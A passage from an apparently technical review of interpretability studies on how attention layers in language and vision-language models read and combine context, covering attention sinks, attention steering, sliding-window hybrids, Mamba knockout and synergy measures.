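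The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. Because the bias was the same everywhere, a useful change in one layer could cancel a harmful one in another, so the null results don't show what the bias did in any particular layer. The paper also reports effects as changes in "degradation" without defining the measure for this experiment. Elsewhere it uses the word both for the fall in attention with distance and for worse predictions, and only worse predictions would show that the model's behaviour changed.

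The shift is also puzzlingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies a favoured token's weight, relative to the others, by 7.4, so in a head where function words have 30 percent of the attention, their share should rise to 76 percent, far more than a 24 percent increase. The reported figures would fit heads in which function words already had about 80 percent. Changes in the later layers' scores could also have offset some of the bias. The check may instead have averaged over all tokens, since OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is the same as its average attention to any token five positions back.

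Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens and acknowledge that attention sinks might have absorbed the bias farther away. According to the formula, a single head's weights on near and far function words grow by the same factor. But long-range and short-range heads may respond differently, so the size of the shift at long distances remains unknown.

The harm in LLaMA-3B is probably the least reliable result. The weakest bias did the most harm, even though by itself it can raise a token's weight by at most 11 percent, and the paper calls the finding preliminary because it rests on two seeds. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 512 tokens long.

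The paper uses two other experiments to support its conclusion. In one, inserting commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007 in GPT-2, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. The authors argue that a new comma gives the model another vector to collect context in, whereas a bias only makes it read more from existing vectors. But the random words were inserted at random positions, so position may explain the difference.

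In the other experiment, models had to retrieve a name from among similar facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all three wrong ones in 84.0 percent of trials, and LLaMA-1B did so in 58.5 percent. OPT's attention falls off less with distance, so the model that keeps more attention on distant tokens also retrieves better. The paper wrongly describes this result as the opposite of what the models' attention would predict. The comparison doesn't support the claim that attention decay is irrelevant, but two models that differ in many ways can't establish that it matters either.

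### Gains from moving attention off sinks

Studies have reported that redistributing attention improves models that answer questions about images. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a few image tokens, mostly in the background, receive high attention whatever the text is about. Blocking attention from the text to these tokens, called visual sinks, hardly changed performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly.

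They then moved 60 percent of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to the non-sink image tokens. They did this only in heads outside the last layer that gave at least 0.2 of their attention to the image and most of that to non-sink tokens. Suppose such a head gives 0.70 to a text sink, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.20 to the rest of the image and 0.05 to other text. The shift moves 0.45 to the rest of the image, which now gets 0.65.

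Scores rose on every benchmark in all six models. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained an average of 1.6 points across the nine general benchmarks that share a 100-point scale. Its largest gain was on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, where accuracy rose from 50.0 to 53.7 percent. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained an average of 0.7 points. The smallest gains are uncertain because the tables give no margins of error and Kang and colleagues set the threshold for selecting heads separately for each type of task.

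In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving attention from the sinks to image tokens raised F1 from 85.9 to 86.5 on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there. Moving it to text tokens instead lowered F1 to 70.3. The effect therefore depends on where the attention goes, because weakening the sinks alone would have had the same effect in both cases.

When the researchers applied the shift to all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. The formula suggests that this happened because the shift makes idle heads active. For example, a head that is idle on this text might have 0.95 of its attention on sinks and 0.01 on the rest of the image. Moving 60 percent of the sinks' attention to the rest of the image raises that share to 0.58, so the head starts writing large amounts of image content that the later layers do not normally receive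 from it.

Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, made a much smaller change. They looked for heads that attend most to the patches containing the relevant words while the model copies an answer from an image of text, and called them optical character recognition (OCR) heads. In the four highest-scoring heads, they moved attention from the first token to all others, with the share set to 0.4. They also masked OCR heads. The table gives F1 on questions about single-page and multi-page documents.

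| Model and test | Intact | Top 5 OCR heads masked | Attention moved in top 4 OCR heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, single page | 76.3 | 74.1 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, several pages | 69.1 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| InternVL2-8B, single page | 39.1 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| InternVL2-8B, several pages | 35.0 | 32.8 | 35.8 |

Scores fall when these heads output less and rise slightly when they output more, as we would expect if the model needs the text they bring in. For comparison, the researchers redistributed attention in four retrieval heads, which changed scores by −0.3 to +0.3 points. But they gave no margins of error for the redistribution results and did not test redistribution in random heads. Masking five random heads changed scores by up to 1.2 points, so gains of 0.3 to 0.9 points could be noise.

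The study doesn't point to particular layers either. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the heads most active on both "1" and "i" are in layers 2, 3, 14 and 17.

### More attention without better answers

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used the benchmark V*, a set of questions about small objects in large images, with each object's location marked. They moved the attention on visual sinks to the other image tokens, once in all heads and once only in heads that gave more than half their attention to the image.

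Attention to the object rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat. The shift did change some answers, since only 89 to 97 percent matched the originals. Accuracy also had room to improve, as Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 73 percent of questions correctly in this setting.

The researchers found that the keys of visual sinks point in the same direction as the key of the model's text sink. In a second experiment, they shifted the visual sinks' keys along that direction, which returned the sinks' attention to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points in the four models with strong visual sinks and full attention in every layer. The formula for moved attention predicts such a small effect because, in these models, the value vectors of both kinds of sink are short and point in similar directions, so $v_t-v_s$ is close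 to zero.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies moved different attention in different heads. Kang and colleagues took attention from both visual sinks and text sinks, which hold a much larger share, and gave it to image tokens in heads that already read the image. Zhang and colleagues took it only from visual sinks. The heads with the strongest visual sinks give the object very little attention, and freed attention is distributed according to what tokens already receive, so most of it in those heads goes to other parts of the image. The choice of sinks may also explain why changing all heads was disastrous in Kang and colleagues' study but harmless in Zhang and colleagues', where heads that attended mainly to the text sink mostly stayed idle.

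The task and the baseline may also matter. The objects on V* cover only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens, so even 2.6 times the usual attention can be a small amount. The largest gains in the earlier study were in an older model. Gains were already smaller in Qwen2-VL-7B, averaging 0.7 points, and flat accuracy on one benchmark can't rule out a gain that small. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

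Redistributing attention away from a supposed sink can also remove information. In Gemma-4, an open Google model, most layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens can't attend to the text sink. Zhang and colleagues found that the visual sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output. Researchers should therefore check the value vectors before they assume that attention to a sink can be redistributed without losing information.

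### Constant and uniform patterns

Replacing a head's whole attention pattern with constant weights tests whether those weights need to depend on the input. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues introduced PAPA, which replaces a head's attention weights with their average over many inputs. They tested several models from the BERT era on six tasks. With constant weights in every head, performance fell by an average of only 8 percent compared with normal attention. Replacing half of the patterns made little or no difference, but models that performed better with normal attention lost more performance when it was replaced.

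This shows that those models could do much of what those tasks require without choosing tokens by content. A head with constant weights still reads from other tokens, so the result doesn't show that the models could do without context. Retrieval failed completely in Gema and colleagues' test of 50 heads, which suggests that long texts can require more selection. A constant pattern can't follow a fact whose position changes from text to text.

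Uniform attention can even support a computation that depends on the entire text. Suppose a model has to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. This requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner and that the totals are equal. Give each opening bracket the value 1 and each closing bracket the value −1. With uniform attention, the first layer computes at every position $j$

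$$\frac{o(j)-c(j)}{j}$$

where $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ count the opening and closing brackets so far. The MLP can mark each position where this is negative. In the second layer, uniform attention from the end of the string averages the marks, and the result is above zero if there is any violation. For "())(", the first layer gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the second finds an average mark of 1/12. The totals are equal if the first-layer average at the end is 0. Selective attention is therefore unnecessary here, although the answer depends on every bracket and on their order. A null result from uniform attention can't show that a layer fails to integrate context.

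Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers on a related task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* The training strings fitted both the nesting rule and a simpler rule that compares only the totals. To see which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings for which the two rules give different answers. Some models with two or three layers had learned the nesting rule, but none with one layer had.

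Many models that learned nesting had heads whose attention distinguished positions that violate nesting from those that don't. This pattern predicted which rule a model followed, but ablation showed that some of these heads suppress the nesting rule. Disturbing a head's attention can thus strengthen the behaviour that its pattern seems to explain. The effects of ablation on strings like those in training were also only weakly related to its effects on the new strings, so a result from one kind of text may not hold for another.

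### Steering chosen heads and layers

Methods for steering attention usually aim to improve a model's answers, but they also give some evidence about where redistribution has an effect. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, it multiplies attention to all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is equivalent to adding a bias of about 4.6 to the marked tokens' scores before the softmax, a much stronger intervention than Dangal and Shakya's.

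PASTA finds suitable heads by steering them one at a time on small samples from several tasks. This can locate effects in individual layers, unlike a single bias applied to the whole model. But the search selects heads for which steering improves the answers. Steering a head that already attends correctly to the marked text may not improve them, even if the model depends on that head.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) tests a later steering method, ZeroTuning, which scales attention to the first token up or down. It compares ZeroTuning with ordinary step-by-step prompting in four image models and two text models, averaging accuracy over four benchmarks for each model. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points in three models and fell by 1.2 to 2.4 points in the other three. One of the possible settings leaves attention unchanged, so the losses mean either that the settings chosen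 on a small calibration sample did not suit the remaining questions, or that the comparison differed in some other way.

Zhu and colleagues' own method changes what the first token contains. Normally that token can attend only to itself, so its vector is almost the same for every prompt. They let it attend to the entire prompt in a single layer, which makes the result available to later layers. To test whether the token's vector identified the right prompt among 500, they compared it with the average vector of each prompt's other tokens. At the best layer, it identified the right prompt in 68 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

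One layer's attention can therefore gather enough information into one vector to identify the prompt. However, matching an average requires only a rough summary, so the layer may not have combined any facts. Changing the mask also gives the first token an ability it never had in training, so the experiment shows what a layer can do under the new mask rather than what it normally does.

As a side effect, the edit shifted attention in later layers, but larger shifts did not bring larger gains. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the first token fell by 2 percentage points, and accuracy was 3.60 points above the best competing method. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the first token fell by 52 points, and the accuracy advantage was 1.36 points. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the layer that worked best on a small sample. This is one of the few studies that varied the layer, but its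 edit changed both the first token's content and the attention to other tokens, so it cannot separate their effects.

### What the outcomes imply

If performance improves when certain heads attend more to a passage, those heads can pass on information from its tokens that later layers can use. This doesn't show that the model normally uses those heads to get information from the passage, because the improvement may come from a contribution they hardly make in an ordinary run.

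Moving attention can hurt performance by taking it from tokens the model needs, by sending it to misleading tokens, or by making the head's output much larger than usual. When Kang and colleagues moved attention from sinks to the text, performance on POPE fell. This drop more likely came from the added attention to the text than from the lost attention to sinks, because moving the same attention to the image did no harm.

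A null result has even more possible causes. The change in attention may have been too small, the value vectors may have been nearly the same, later layers may have compensated, or the model may already have been attending to enough of the context. Opposite effects in different heads can also cancel, which is why we can infer so little from a null result when the change applies to the whole model.

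The studies also differ in what they held constant:

| Study | Where attention changed | Strength | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangal and Shakya | all heads in all layers | four biases | no bias |
| Kang and colleagues | selected heads, all layers but the last | 60 percent of sink attention | text as the destination, all heads |
| Baek and colleagues | four heads | setting of 0.4 | four retrieval heads |
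| Zhang and colleagues | all heads or image-focused heads, every layer | all attention on visual sinks | attention returned to the text sink |
| Zhu and colleagues | first token in one calibrated layer | full access to the prompt | other steering methods |

Zhang and colleagues also redirected attention in single layers. When they gave eight random image tokens the key of the text sink, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image. Random keys of the same length, used as a control, drew at most 9 percent. This shows that the method can move attention precisely in one layer, but they measured only attention, not the models' answers.

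### A layer-by-layer test

None of these studies tested each layer separately with several doses and matched control tokens. Such a test could use questions whose answer is in a distant passage $T$. In one layer, the researcher moves a fixed amount of attention $\varepsilon$ from the sink to the passage and records the score $y_l(T,\varepsilon)$ of the correct answer. A second run moves the same amount to control tokens $C$. The effect of the passage is then

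$$G_l(\varepsilon)=y_l(T,\varepsilon)-y_l(C,\varepsilon)$$

The attention comes from the same sink in both runs, so what the sink loses cancels out of the difference in the layer's attention output:

$$\varepsilon\sum_h\left(\bar v^{\,h}_T-\bar v^{\,h}_C\right)W^h_O$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average value vector of the tokens that receive the attention, weighted by how much each receives. Fixing $\varepsilon$ is better than fixing the bias or the share $p$, because fixing either of those would move different amounts of attention in different heads. Suitable values of $\varepsilon$ might be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10, using only heads with at least that much attention on the sink. A real effect of the passage should grow steadily as $\varepsilon$ increases over small values. If the effect appears only at the largest value, the head's output may have left its normal range.

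The control tokens should come from before the passage because, in a model with a causal mask, they can't contain information from it, while later tokens may have picked up the answer and passed it on. The controls should also match the passage's tokens in the attention they originally received and the length of their value vectors. Varying the passage's position across texts would make the average distances equal.

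The test should also take attention away from the passage and give it to the sink. Suppose that moving 0.10 in each direction changes the answer's score in one of these ways:

| Sink to passage | Sink to controls | Passage to sink | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | the model uses what the layer reads and benefits from more |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | the model uses it and already reads enough |
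| +0.8 | 0 | 0 | the information is available, but the model does not depend on this layer to read it |
| +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | the effect comes from a weaker sink or a larger output |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no sign that the model uses the passage through this layer |

The last column is possible only in heads that give the passage at least 0.10 of their attention, so other heads would need a smaller dose. Self-repair is still possible even if all three runs give a result of zero. The researcher could check for part of it by holding all later attention weights fixed, as in a pattern-preserving ablation.

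Changing the fact in the passage would provide a further check. If the passage names a different person, extra attention to it should raise that person's score instead of the original person's. If the scores don't change this way, the layer may be responding to the passage's position or general topic.

With 36 layers, three doses and several distances, some effects will look large by chance. The researcher could pick out promising layers on half of the texts and confirm them on the other half, including texts of a different kind. If a layer passes at 5,000 tokens, it can bring in usable information from that far away. If the score also falls when attention moves from the passage to the sink, the answer depends on the layer's attention to that passage. To test whether a layer combines information from two passages, the researcher would have to direct attention to each one separately and to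 both together.

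## Models whose layers have a known reach

The methods so far are meant to measure how far back a trained layer reads. In models that mix global and local attention layers, part of the answer is known from the design. A global layer has the usual causal mask and can attend to all the preceding text. A local layer also masks every token more than a fixed distance back, so it can attend only within a sliding window. A probe must therefore be wrong if it shows a local layer reading directly from beyond its window.

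The check works in one direction only, because a global layer may still read just the last few words.

Zhang and colleagues gave three of Google's Gemma-4 models a prompt containing some text, an image and a question, in that order. When the image took up 1,120 tokens, the text was outside the local layers' window, and the share of the question tokens' attention that went to the text in those layers was 0.00. When the image took up 280 tokens, the whole prompt fitted in the window, and the share was 0.37 to 0.49.

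Attention maps pass this test automatically, because they include the mask. The test is more useful for scores that combine several quantities, such as the one Gema and colleagues used to find retrieval heads. In Gemma-3-12B, their highest-scoring groups of heads ranged from the first layer to the last. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the first layer is local, with a window of 1,024 tokens, while the test texts were up to 5,000 tokens long. If the hidden statement lies outside the window, it contributes exactly zero through that layer, and there is no earlier layer to relay it. Because the score subtracts the contribution of the rest of the text, it can then be positive only if that contribution is negative. A first-layer group must therefore rank high because of statements near the end of the text or because of this subtraction.

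### Mixing local and global layers

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model that alternates between the two kinds of layer. Later models often have fewer global layers or shorter windows:

| Model | Local layers per global layer | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 (4 in the smallest model) | 512 or 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 1 | 128 |
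| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 3 | 2,048 |

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the global layers of Gemma 3 4B as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, counting from 1. The other layers, including the last few, are local, so after layer 30 the final token cannot attend directly to tokens thousands of positions back. Gemma 4 31B has 50 local and 10 global layers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026).

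Developers use local layers mainly to save memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of every token that later tokens can still attend to. In Google DeepMind's tests with a text of 32,000 tokens, this storage added 60 percent to the memory of a model with only global layers, but less than 15 percent with three local layers per global layer and a window of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity barely changed even with seven local layers per global layer, or with a considerably smaller window.

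Perplexity is a weak test of whether a model uses distant text, because it averages over all tokens and nearby text is enough to predict most of them. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) instead used a benchmark of reasoning over long texts to look for global layers that gpt-oss-120B could do without. They limited one global layer at a time to a window of 8,192 tokens and measured the model's accuracy. They then converted 8 of the 18 global layers to windowed layers, removed some of the model's other parts and trained the result further. The final model matched the original's average accuracy. As with Voita and colleagues' pruned translation model, the training let the remaining layers adapt, so the original may have used all 18 global layers.

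A low share of global layers does not by itself prevent retrieval from long texts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 66.4 for Gemma 4 31B and 13.5 for Gemma 3 27B on a test with eight hidden items in 128,000 tokens. Both models have five local layers per global one, but they differ in training and in how they encode position, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

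### How far stacked windows reach

Relays let a local layer deliver information from outside its window. With a window of $W$ tokens, including the current one, each layer can move information at most $W-1$ positions. After $L$ local layers, the greatest possible distance is

$$R_L=L\,(W-1)$$

The five local layers at the start of Gemma 3 can therefore bring in information from up to 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 tokens back. The sixth layer is global, so after it any token may contain information from any earlier position. A head in layer 7 can pick up a fact from 100,000 tokens back by attending to the token just before the current one.

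In practice, much less information may travel that far. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that effective reach stays proportional to a single window regardless of depth, partly because attention dilutes information by averaging and partly because the residual stream gives more weight to what a token already contains. Suppose each layer keeps 0.9 of a token's own vector and takes 0.1 from earlier tokens. After five layers, about 0.33 of the result has moved exactly once, but only 0.00001 has moved the five times needed to cover the full distance. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) makes the milder claim that effective reach grows with depth, but more slowly than the formula suggests. A trained model could still preserve a few important facts better than an average would.

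*INTRA* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096-token windows in all 32 layers and some further training. The model's nominal reach is 131,040 tokens, but its score on a needle-in-a-haystack test fell from 1.000 at 4,000 tokens to 0.111 at 32,000.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested relays over shorter distances. Five models ran with keys and values for only the latest 512 tokens, even in layers that are normally global, without further training. Each prompt contained a secret code and some filler, then asked for the code. The model chose from four candidates, so guessing would score 25 percent. When the final token could no longer attend to the code, Muse Glimmer scored 100 percent, Mistral 7B 97, Llama 3.1 8B 82, and two Qwen2.5 models 47 and 32.

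Only the final token had lost access to the code in this test, so the words of the question could have attended to the code and passed it on over a short distance. In a harder version, the code left the window before the question began. An instruction earlier in the prompt specified which marker would precede the code. When fewer than 512 filler tokens separated the instruction from the marker, Glimmer averaged 95.4 percent and Mistral 54.2. With 512 or more, they averaged 62.9 and 39.9, and the other three models were near chance. The filler tokens after the code must have carried it forward without access to the exact question.

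Glimmer and Mistral are also the two models with sliding windows in their published designs, which suggests that training with windows encourages relays. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models differ in many other ways. Size, at least, can't explain why Mistral did better than the slightly larger Llama. The code was always less than 800 tokens from the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about relays through many windows.

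### Removing attention from hybrid models

Other hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, often state-space models. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state at each token. The state can carry information over any distance, but the layer can't look back at an earlier token for something it did not store.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three such models:

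| Model | Layers | Attention layers | Heads in each | Attention covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 26 | 8 | 10 | 2,048 tokens |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 38 | 12 | 16 | 2,048 tokens |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4 | 32 | whole text |

They hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in essays of up to 4,096 tokens and asked about it. They let each model process the prompt normally, then set the output of all attention heads to zero while it wrote the answer. All three models scored zero. Repeating the text and question in the prompt, a technique that can help recurrent models, made no difference. The recurrent layers had processed the sentence while attention was working, yet they couldn't reproduce it once attention was off.

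General damage from zero ablation is unlikely to explain Jamba's results. With attention removed even while it read the prompt, the model lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with mostly short texts, but about 42 points on MMLU. Michalak and Abreu conclude that attention specialises in retrieval and that the two kinds of layer have entirely separate functions. The MMLU result could fit this view, since the model has to refer back to five worked examples and the answer options. But it could also mean that attention does more than retrieval.

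*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives some reason to suspect the latter. In two hybrid models, steering worked mainly through the attention layers, both on questions about stored facts and on questions about a given text.

The minimum number of heads needed is less clear. Michalak and Abreu write in their summary that 15 percent of heads, or about 5 of Jamba's 32 per layer, preserve near-perfect retrieval. In their detailed results, they report Jamba's collapse at 6 heads in one place and 4 in another.

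When RecurrentGemma-2B could not attend to the needle sentence while answering, its score fell from 50.3 to 3.7 percent. Removing all attention while it read the prompt and restoring it for the answer did no harm (68.8 percent). Most retrieval was therefore a direct lookup while answering. For needles more than 2,048 tokens back, which the answer can't attend to, retrieval required attention to the needle while the model read the prompt, as we would expect from a relay. But the intact model scored only 50.3 percent, and several restrictions raised its score, so only the falls to near zero are easy to interpret. All the prompts also used the same needle sentence.

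Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, started from an ordinary Transformer instead. They kept only the heads whose removal hurt performance on a synthetic retrieval task and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. Keeping 2 percent of the heads, or 10 in a model with a billion parameters, recovered over 95 percent of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that retrieval heads are rare, although here too the rest of the model could adapt.

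### Mamba Knockout

Mamba is a language model built from state-space layers, with no attention at all. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found a way to block information between chosen tokens in it. For one feature of the input, $u_t$, a layer computes

$$z_t=A_t z_{t-1}+B_t u_t,\qquad y_t=C_t z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the state. Substituting each state into the next gives a sum over tokens:

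$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}M_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad M_{ij}=C_i\,A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$$

The number $M_{ij}$ plays the role of an attention weight, and setting it to zero stops token $i$ from receiving information from token $j$. This intervention is cleaner than attention knockout in that removing one coefficient leaves the others unchanged, because no softmax forces them to sum to 1.

Endy and colleagues compared GPT-2 with two versions of Mamba and the related Falcon-Mamba. They used 672 factual prompts that every model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked nine layers at a time.

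| Blocked from the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | large drop in the later middle layers | large drop in the later middle layers |
| Relation | large drop in the earliest layers | drop mainly in later layers |
| First token | large drop | little effect |

The first-token result supports the explanation that blocking a sink does damage by forcing attention elsewhere. Nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models, which also use softmax, showed strong effects from the first position.

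The subject result suggests that late retrieval of the subject doesn't depend specifically on attention. The relation result is a reason not to generalise further, because models that give the same answers to the same prompts take in the relation at different depths. In the first version of Mamba and in Falcon-Mamba, blocking information flow from the last token to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1. Endy and colleagues can't explain this increase.

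The factors $A$ also show how far each feature can carry information. If $A$ is always 0.9, only 0.5 percent of a signal remains after 50 tokens, but if it is always 0.999, 95 percent remains. Endy and colleagues blocked the slowest-decaying third of the features and, separately, the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. So the parameters correctly predicted which features would matter for bringing information from the subject.

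The knockout does not block every route between tokens. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens and stays active during the knockout. Information can still pass indirectly through other tokens, as it can in a Transformer.

### What carries over to ordinary Transformers

Ordinary Transformers seem to develop a similar split between local and long-range attention, even though their layers' reach isn't restricted. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, many heads attend mainly to nearby text and only a few carry long-range information. This would help explain why a few global layers can be enough.

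Researchers can also impose a known reach on one layer of an ordinary model. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) restricted one layer of Qwen3-4B at a time to a sliding window and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. They then kept full attention only in the quarter of layers where the restriction lowered that probability most. The model scored 64.6 percent on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 65.0 percent when half of the layers, in a regular pattern, had full attention. Restricting a layer tests whether its long-range attention is necessary more directly than removing heads does, because the layer can still read nearby text.

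Like head removal, limiting a layer's attention to a window misses layers that can replace one another. A window can also cut a layer off from the attention sink at the start of the text. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes severe damage when the first few tokens drop out of view, so a fair test should keep them visible. Tang and colleagues checked for general sensitivity to the change and report that their scores are consistent with a need for long-range attention.

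The comparison with restricted models fails where training under a restriction changes what the layers learn. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* studies a hybrid of sliding-window and recurrent layers, in which training with short windows made the recurrent layers better at long-term memory because the model could rely less on attention. Larger windows did not improve performance on long texts. In pure state-space models, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found channels whose removal weakened copying from context more than removing random channels did. Recurrent layers can therefore learn some retrieval when nothing else in the model does it. Their failure to retrieve in Jamba, where training left retrieval to attention, doesn't establish what such layers can do.

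Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that, under certain assumptions, local and global attention can each recognise patterns that the other can't. In their experiments, models with both kinds of layer outperformed models with only global layers. A local layer in Gemma 3 may therefore compute something that no layer computes in a fully global model.

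Models with known reach are better for testing methods than for predicting where another model integrates context. If a score wrongly indicates that local layers in Gemma 3 read distant tokens, we have reason to distrust it in Llama too. But we can infer little about Llama from the depth at which Gemma 3 reads distant tokens, because Gemma's designers chose which layers could do so.

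## Measuring whether heads combine information

A hybrid model's design limits how far back some layers can read, but it doesn't show whether a layer combines what it reads. Several groups have tried to measure this with a branch of information theory that separates the information two sources provide together from what each provides alone.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. With two sources, partial information decomposition splits the total into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, each source may have some unique information, and synergistic information is available only from both together:

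$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2$$

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, the exactly-one rule used earlier as an example of combination. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent coin flips, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Someone who knows only $X_1$ or only $X_2$ still has an even chance of guessing $Y$, but knowing both determines $Y$, so all of the information they provide about $Y$ is synergistic.

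| Rule for $Y$ | From $X_1$ alone | From $X_2$ alone | From both | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, where $X_2$ is a copy of it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit redundant |
| $X_1$, where $X_2$ is independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit unique to $X_1$ |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit synergistic |
| $X_1+X_2$, independent flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | at least 0.5 bits synergistic |

The plain sum in the last row contains synergistic information, because a total of 1 could come from either flip and only both flips together determine the total. The earlier test for combination, which checks whether the effect of one token depends on the other, gives zero for the same sum. Synergy is therefore the weaker requirement, and an attention head that only adds up value vectors can meet it.

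The three equations have four unknowns, so researchers need to define one of them separately. A common choice is to set the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) note that this choice is standard for normally distributed variables but may be unsuitable for other variables, and that no definition is best for every purpose.

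### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to attention heads. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families 60 short prompts, ten in each of six categories ranging from correcting grammar to writing about emotions. Each model wrote 100 tokens in reply.

At every generated token, they recorded one number per head, the length (norm) of its attention output:

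$$a(h,t)=\Big\lVert \sum_j a_{tj}\,v_j\Big\rVert_2$$

This gave each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two heads' numbers at one token carry about their numbers at the next. At each token, this information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head or synergistic, so integrated information decomposition splits it into 16 parts, one for each combination across the two tokens. They used two of these parts. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together provide at both tokens, and persistent redundancy is information that each head provides on its own at both.

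They averaged these values over tokens and prompts, then over all the pairs that include a given head. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other to get a synergy-redundancy rank. A high value means that a head's relations with other heads are mostly synergistic.

The average rank was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and low again near the output. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they analyzed its experts instead of its heads. (Experts are alternative sub-networks within a layer, and the model activates a few of them for each token.) The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core.

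In Pythia-1B, the ranks showed no pattern across layers at the earliest training steps, and the middle peak emerged gradually. The Transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the peak. However, the ranks are relative, and the comparison between models rescales each model's values to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show which layers score higher than others in the same model, not how much synergy any layer has.

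### Removing, disturbing and training the core

The researchers then switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with removal in random order. They gave the damaged model text that the intact model had written and measured how much its next-token probabilities differed from the intact model's. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than random removal in all four models tested, including DeepSeek with its experts.

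In a second experiment, they added random noise to the parameters of the 25 percent most synergistic heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell considerably more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads. The noise affected the parameters that produce a head's queries and those that write its output to the residual stream, so it disturbed both where the head attended and what it wrote there.

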